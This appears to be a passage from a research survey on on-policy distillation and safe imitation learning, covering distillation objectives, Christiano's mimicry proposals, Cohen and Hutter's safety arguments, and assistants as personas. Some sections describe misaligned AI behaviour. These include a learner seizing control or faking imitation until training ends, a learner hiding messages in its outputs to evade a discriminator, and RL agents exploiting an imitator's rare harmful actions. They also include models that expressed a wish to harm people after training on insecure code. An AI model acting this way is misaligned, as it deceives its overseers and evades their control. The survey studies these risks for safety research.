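Noise or misspecification alone can make fine-tuning fail. In the arithmetic test, noise alone did so with models of the same kind, and the one-step theorem requires no noise. The GSM8K result with the clean teacher also fits the misspecification account, because that student was about a quarter of its teacher's size. The exponential effect of noise also depends on mistakes spoiling everything after them. A teacher that corrects its errors still produces useful text afterwards, so noise may do far less harm with modern reasoning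 models than in the worst case.

### Judging a student on texts it would not write

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) shows that training on student text can also favour the wrong student. Suppose a teacher uses method A for half of its answers and method B for the other half. One student almost always uses A and then matches the teacher perfectly, but in the rare case that it starts with B, it is 20 nats off from the teacher. The other student always uses B and is 10 nats off, though it would be only 5 nats off if it started with A. Choosing only one method adds 0.7 nats for each student.

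| Texts used for the comparison | Loss of the A student | Loss of the B student |
|---|---|---|
| Each student's own (the true objective) | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| The B student's | 20.7 | 10.7 |
| The teacher's | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| The teacher's, with each text's loss capped at 1 | 0.85 | 1 |

The A student is far better by the true objective. But if training starts with the B student and compares both on the B student's texts, the A student looks worse because of a situation it would almost never enter. Liu and colleagues prove that training can get stuck this way under a broad class of common objectives, including local versions of forward and reverse KL. The proof assumes that the learner chooses between two fixed policies. Gradient training could move the B student gradually towards using A, so the result shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

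Their correction for on-policy training weights each prefix by how often the candidate would write it divided by how often the current student does, up to a maximum of 1. The A student's large loss after B then gets almost no weight. The method also caps the total loss on each text.

With the cap, on-policy text turns out to be unnecessary. If the teacher reveals its whole next-token distribution, choosing the student with the lowest capped loss on the teacher's own texts gives the same guarantee as the corrected on-policy method. After $T$ texts, both ensure with high probability that

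$$L(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;B\Big(\min_{\pi\in\Pi}L(\pi)+\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}\Big)$$

where $L$ is the reverse KL over whole texts and $B$ limits how much of it can come from rare texts with very large losses. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, but $B$ can itself grow with the length of the text.

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' one-step theorem. Their learner is given only the answer the expert chose, so it may need a thousand demonstrations to get a usable one that the expert gives 0.1% of the time. A learner given the expert's whole distribution finds that answer on the first visit.

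The amount of information the teacher gives matters most in the lightweight version of on-policy distillation, where the student learns only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. If the teacher prefers a token that the student never tries, the student won't find out. Liu and colleagues prove that such a student can need more texts by a factor that grows with the number of possible tokens or candidate policies, whichever is smaller, up to a limit set by how far those policies can stray from the teacher. Teacher-written text avoids this problem because it contains the preferred tokens. The problem should also be much smaller for a student that gives those tokens a reasonable probability from the start. The paper is purely theoretical, and its on-policy algorithm can't run on a language model as it stands because it compares every candidate policy.

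### When the teacher's scores mislead

A teacher that rarely produces flawed text may give poor guidance on how to continue it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this *reversed exposure bias*. Their more informative finding is that the teacher's predictions on student text moved further from its predictions on its own text as the context grew longer. They also found that a student gave its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher did, but this must be true on average for any imperfect student, since the average difference in log-probability is the reverse KL, which is never negative.

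*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* gives stronger evidence. When the teacher took over partway through a student's response, the teacher's chance of reaching the right answer fell towards the student's as the student's part got longer. Students trained with scores for only the first 30% of each response's tokens did about as well as those trained with scores for all of them, while students trained with scores for only the last 30% learned almost nothing.

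Poor scores late in a response would explain this result, but so would the greater importance of early tokens, which often settle how the student will approach a problem. In both cases, it makes sense to give later tokens less weight. The paper derives a weight from the ratio of teacher to student probabilities for the text so far. That ratio varied too much to use, so the researchers replaced it with

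$$w_t=1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|r_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|r_k|}$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. The weight falls from 1 to 0 as disagreement accumulates. On AIME 2025, it raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 6.9 points after ten training steps but by only 1.7 points at the end of training, so most of the benefit was speed.

Wang and colleagues instead stop the student when its reasoning goes wrong. The teacher checks the probability of each reasoning step and accepts lower values where its own predictions are uncertain. If a step's probability is too low, the method goes back to the point where the probability dropped most, and the teacher continues from just before it. The training text contains the student's faulty steps, a sentence marking the change of course, and the teacher's correction, which gives the student examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Accuracy on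 reasoning tasks rose by about 3% on average.

### Estimating the divergence from a few tokens

Even a reliable teacher can give a noisy signal if training uses only the sampled token. If a student assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two tokens and the teacher assigns 50% to each, the reverse KL is 0.37 nats. The reward is −0.59 nine times out of ten and 1.61 otherwise, so it averages −0.37, the negative of the reverse KL, but single samples vary widely.

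Using the student's $k$ most likely tokens reduces this noise. However, the usual version rescales both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over those tokens, which hides errors on all other tokens. Suppose the student puts 10% of its probability outside the top $k$ and the teacher puts 1% there, while the two agree on the relative probabilities within each group. The true reverse KL is 0.14 nats, but the rescaled version is zero.

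In *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) correct this by computing the top tokens' contributions exactly, without rescaling, and adding the sampled token's contribution when that token falls outside the top $k$. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks with $k=16$. The teacher scored 47.7%.

| Tokens used at each position | 4B student | 1.7B student |
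|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 21.8% | 17.7% |
| Sampled token only | 40.7% | 24.2% |
| Top 16, rescaled | 40.7% | 24.8% |
| Top 16, plus correction | 45.1% | 28.9% |

The first method is unbiased but very noisy, and the rescaled one is less noisy but biased. They did about equally well, and removing both problems added more than 4 points. Meng and colleagues did not test the full vocabulary because of the computing resources it requires, so we don't know how much accuracy the corrected version still loses by not using it.

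Single tokens can also produce extreme rewards. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a billion, the reward is about −20, which can dominate an update. Xing and colleagues compared several remedies on a student with 1.5 billion parameters. The student averaged 41.3% on three mathematics benchmarks before distillation and 46.8% after the ordinary method. Capping extreme rewards or ignoring the tokens that produced them raised the average to almost 48%.

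Xing and colleagues' own method keeps each token's usual reward with probability $\min(\pi_T/\pi_\theta,1)$, so a token with one-tenth the probability under the teacher that it has under the student keeps its reward 10% of the time. Otherwise, the method applies forward KL at that position, computed over only the teacher's most likely tokens. It also has the student continue from openings written by the teacher. This version reached 49.9% accuracy. Applying the truncated forward KL at every position, with no reverse KL, reduced accuracy to 1.4%. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the bias from leaving out most of the vocabulary, so the result is not evidence against forward KL over the full vocabulary.

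### Does on-policy training cause less forgetting?

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could already do. Several studies found that fine-tuning causes more of this forgetting than reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own text. But comparing a model's own text with someone else's changes both the training method and the content of the data, so either could explain the difference in forgetting.

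Zhang and colleagues separated the two to some extent. While their models trained on GSM8K, they tracked scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On-policy distillation from the RL-trained copy of the model lowered MMLU scores by at most half a point. Ordinary fine-tuning on that copy's responses had an equally small effect, although the student generated none of the text. Fine-tuning on responses from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp lowered scores by more than two points. The pattern was the same on Countdown puzzles with larger numbers than those in training. Students of the RL-trained copy did about as well as their teacher, and a student trained on outside solutions did much worse.

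On-policy sampling was therefore not necessary to avoid forgetting here. Forgetting seems to depend on how far the training text is from what the model would already write, and on-policy training is one way to keep it close. This agrees with the earlier theory for mixtures of two normal distributions, in which a learner lost its old behaviour because the new data lacked it.

The evidence on forgetting comes from one model and one benchmark, and it doesn't include on-policy distillation from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If that also lowered the score by two points, the distant teacher would be the cause, whereas almost no drop would mean that training on the student's own text protects against forgetting. Until someone runs that comparison, the data support the narrower conclusion that a developer can limit forgetting without on-policy sampling by fine-tuning on responses from a teacher trained from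 the same starting model.

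## Imitating people safely

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the reward its designers wrote down, including any mistakes in it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent can behave very badly even if its reward departs from the designers' aims only rarely. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, saw imitation as a possible way around this. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user is bad at the task, other AI systems can help with the demonstrations, and the copycat then imitates the user working with those systems.

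Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same reasoning to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did, so a learner that gained such control and then allowed extinction would be imitating people extremely poorly.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments. One is that "achieve the goal optimally" is simpler to describe than "achieve it as a person would", so a learner might adopt the simpler rule and seize control to ensure success. They reply that the learner has to fit all its recordings, and nobody in the recordings plans that thoroughly. Another is that an agent might form inside the learner and imitate people only until training ends. They reply that this agent would do nothing during training except allow the imitation, so training should replace it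 with something simpler. They don't consider this reply conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. Their main argument also assumes that the learner can imitate people well.

### The block tower

Christiano objects that a machine may be unable to do a task the way a person does it. Suppose a person stacks blocks fast, and the tower stands 99% of the time. The learner can build a standing tower only by stacking slowly, which always works. We want it to stack slowly, even though the person never does.

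| Difference from the person | Learner always fast (tower falls) | Learner always slow (tower stands) | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL over trajectories | infinite | infinite | No preference |
| Reverse KL over trajectories | 4.6 nats | infinite | Always fast |
| How often the tower stands | 0.99 | 0.01 | Slow 99% of the time |

Forward KL is infinite for every learner because none can stack a tower fast and have it stand. If fast stacking worked for the learner once in a million attempts, forward KL would be 13.6 nats for a learner that always stacks fast and still infinite for one that always stacks slowly.

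Under reverse KL, a learner that always fails has a loss of only $\ln 100$, because the person also fails 1% of the time. The best learner produces the outcomes it is capable of in the same relative proportions as the person. Even if the person stacked slowly once in a million attempts, the best learner would do so only 0.01% of the time.

Christiano observes that the robot is also hardest to distinguish from the person when it always fails. The Jensen–Shannon divergence confirms this, since it is lower for constant failure (0.67) than for slow success (0.69).

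Matching only the feature "tower stands" works because it ignores speed. But it also copies the person's failures, so the learner that matches best deliberately drops 1% of its towers. If we add "fast" as a second feature with equal weight, the closest learner stacks slowly only 49.5% of the time, so someone has to know which features matter.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also by Christiano, gives a similar example from a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. Abbeel and Ng's method, which looks for a reward that separates the person from the learner, may produce a reward for collecting stars. A learner trained on that reward tries to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the person's score without collecting any.

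### Meeting halfway

Christiano's remedy is for the person to demonstrate the task in a way the learner can copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes this as a three-player game. Hugh is the person, Arthur is the learner, and Eva is a discriminator that guesses which of them produced an attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur.

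With the blocks, Eva first learns that fast attempts come from Hugh. Once Hugh slows down, she can tell his attempts from Arthur's only by whether the tower stands, and Arthur learns to stack slowly. In the video game, Hugh stops collecting stars and Eva trains again. Christiano expects this game to keep much of the copycat's safety because no step rewards Arthur for an effect on the world.

The method can teach only what both players can do in a similar way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur learns neither. Eva must be able to recognise success, and Hugh must understand what distinguishes him from Arthur. He could read this from the weights of a linear classifier, but a neural network would be harder to interpret. Christiano proposes the game but reports no experiments.

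### Fooling a discriminator or predicting the answer

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways to train a learner on complex outputs such as text and pictures. Adversarial training, as in GAIL, rewards the learner for outputs that a discriminator mistakes for a person's. *Retrodiction*, as the page calls it, scores the learner by the log-probability it assigned to the person's actual answer, as in maximum likelihood.

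If people always solve a Sudoku puzzle and the learner can't, a discriminator can detect the failure by checking the grid. But it misses differences that are hard to check for. Suppose people draw original pictures, while the learner alters an existing one. The learner needs only one picture to alter, but the discriminator would have to compare the result with every existing picture. The page's own example is a learner that hides messages in its pictures.

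Training by likelihood does not reward the learner for exploiting such blind spots, because no discriminator scores its output. The learner can still give some probability to hidden messages, because forward KL only slightly penalizes behaviour that the demonstrator would not produce.

A likelihood score also doesn't show how good the model is in absolute terms, because the loss includes the unknown entropy of the person's writing. If a model's loss on an essay is 200 nats, the model may be poor or the essay may have been hard to predict. Sudoku is an exception, since a puzzle with one solution has zero entropy and any loss is error.

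The other difficulty is computational. Suppose a person picks two large primes and writes down only their product. A program can easily imitate this by doing the same. But a model has to recognise the person's number as a product of two such primes to give it the correct probability, and no published method can do this quickly on an ordinary computer for large enough numbers. A variational autoencoder has the same problem, because its encoder would have to recover the primes. So even when behaviour is easy to imitate, we may not be able to efficiently find a model that gives it high likelihood.

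### Rare disasters

A learner that imitates a person closely on average can still be dangerous. Suppose the total variation distance between the learner's episodes and the person's is 0.001. Even if the person never causes a disaster, the learner may cause disasters in up to 1,000 of every million episodes. A forward KL of 0.001 nats allows almost exactly the same number.

More data lowers this limit slowly. If a learner chooses from a million policies and one of them is the person's, Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires about 34 million recorded episodes to ensure, with 95% confidence, fewer than one disaster per million episodes.

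An imitator's rare errors become common if another process searches for them. Developers often fine-tune an imitator by reinforcement learning, with a reverse-KL penalty for diverging from the original imitator. If the original gives a harmful action a probability of 0.1%, an agent that always takes this action has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from it, even though the agent's divergence from a person who never takes the action is infinite.

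Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that this gap persists with an idealised Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable model of the person. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises the reward. The recordings fit both models equally well because the event has never happened. If the second model's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's. An agent can then follow the second model from the event onwards with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats.

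Limiting total variation instead would be worse, because the agent would move probability only to the actions with the highest reward, even if the imitation were perfect.

They also tested the idea with a language model, Mixtral, playing both a teacher and a student. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Silence from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agent learned to say nothing and let the silence continue. Its divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats per conversation. Most of that divergence came early, and staying silent afterwards added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time. The experiment shows how an agent can turn a rare behaviour of an imitator into its usual one, though the result wasn't a disaster and the experiment doesn't test the whole theorem.

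### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks the person when it is uncertain. At each step, it does the following:

1. Weigh the candidate models of the person by how well they explain the person's past actions.
2. Keep the models whose weight is large enough, according to a threshold $\alpha$.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
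4. Use the leftover probability to ask the person, who then chooses the action.

Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to going left and 10% to going right, and another assigns 60% to left and 40% to right. The imitator goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%.

As long as the kept models include the true one, the probability that the imitator chooses an action itself is never higher than the probability that the person would choose it. If the imitator asks the person to choose with probability $\theta$, the total probability of the action, whoever chooses it, is at most $1+\theta$ times the person's. Over a run of 100 steps where $\theta$ never exceeds 5%, any event becomes at most $1.05^{100}\approx131$ times as likely. A disaster that the person would cause in one run in a billion would therefore happen in at most about one run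 in 7.6 million, and a disaster that the person would never cause would not happen.

The true model might still drop out. If its initial weight is $w$, the probability that this ever happens is at most $\alpha/w$. To keep this below one in a million when $w=0.001$, we need $\alpha=10^{-9}$. The limit on how often the imitator asks is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

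where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The chance of asking must therefore shrink eventually, but with two actions the right side is about $5\times10^{31}$. This would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any machine will run.

It asked much less in a small simulation, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients using about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or in about 4% of the steps that required a recommendation, and no client left.

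Unlike most theory of imitation, these results do not assume restarts, so they apply to a learner that cannot start over after a crash. They assume that the person's policy is among the imitator's candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings. The person must also be available whenever the imitator asks, and the environment must respond in the same way whoever chose the action. Nobody has a practical version for large models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest approximating the method with several separately trained models, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

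*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) assumes instead that similar states call for similar actions. The learner asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states, and both its average loss per step and its rate of asking approach zero, even though some mistakes are permanent. But if ten numbers describe a state, reducing the bound on the average loss tenfold takes $10^{22}$ times as many steps.

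### How far today's assistants imitate people

Much of machine learning already imitated people a decade ago. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that translation systems copy translators and image classifiers copy the people who label images. Language models imitate all the writers of their training text, not one trusted person.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an assistant is still largely a character built from this material. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. For example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. On this view, that happened because someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts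 explicitly asked for insecure code, which a person could write without being malicious.

The training material also includes fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write about making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

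Reinforcement learning contributes the rest, and researchers disagree about how much that is. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that early training gave its model MAI-Thinking-1 broad knowledge, but that the model learned how to behave and solve long tasks through reinforcement learning.

Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that reinforcement learning makes a small but valuable change to what a model has already learned by imitation. He roughly guesses that reinforcement learning uses about 20% of training computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* stresses that reinforcement learning provides much less information than next-token prediction. A right-or-wrong verdict on a 10,000-token answer carries at most one bit.

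A small change can still have a large effect. In an example from Byrnes's discussion, a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 10% to 95% raises its chance of solving the problem from one in $10^{20}$ to 36%. One commenter objects that a model's goals and reasoning habits may take up very little information yet matter most for safety. So the amount of information learned from people is weak evidence that an assistant will act as a person would.

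Training methods have also moved away from human demonstrations. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how large-scale reinforcement learning became central in 2025. In 2026, developers began to merge specialist models by on-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek-V4. The final model still learns by imitation, but it imitates other models, so matching them closely does not guarantee that it acts like a person.
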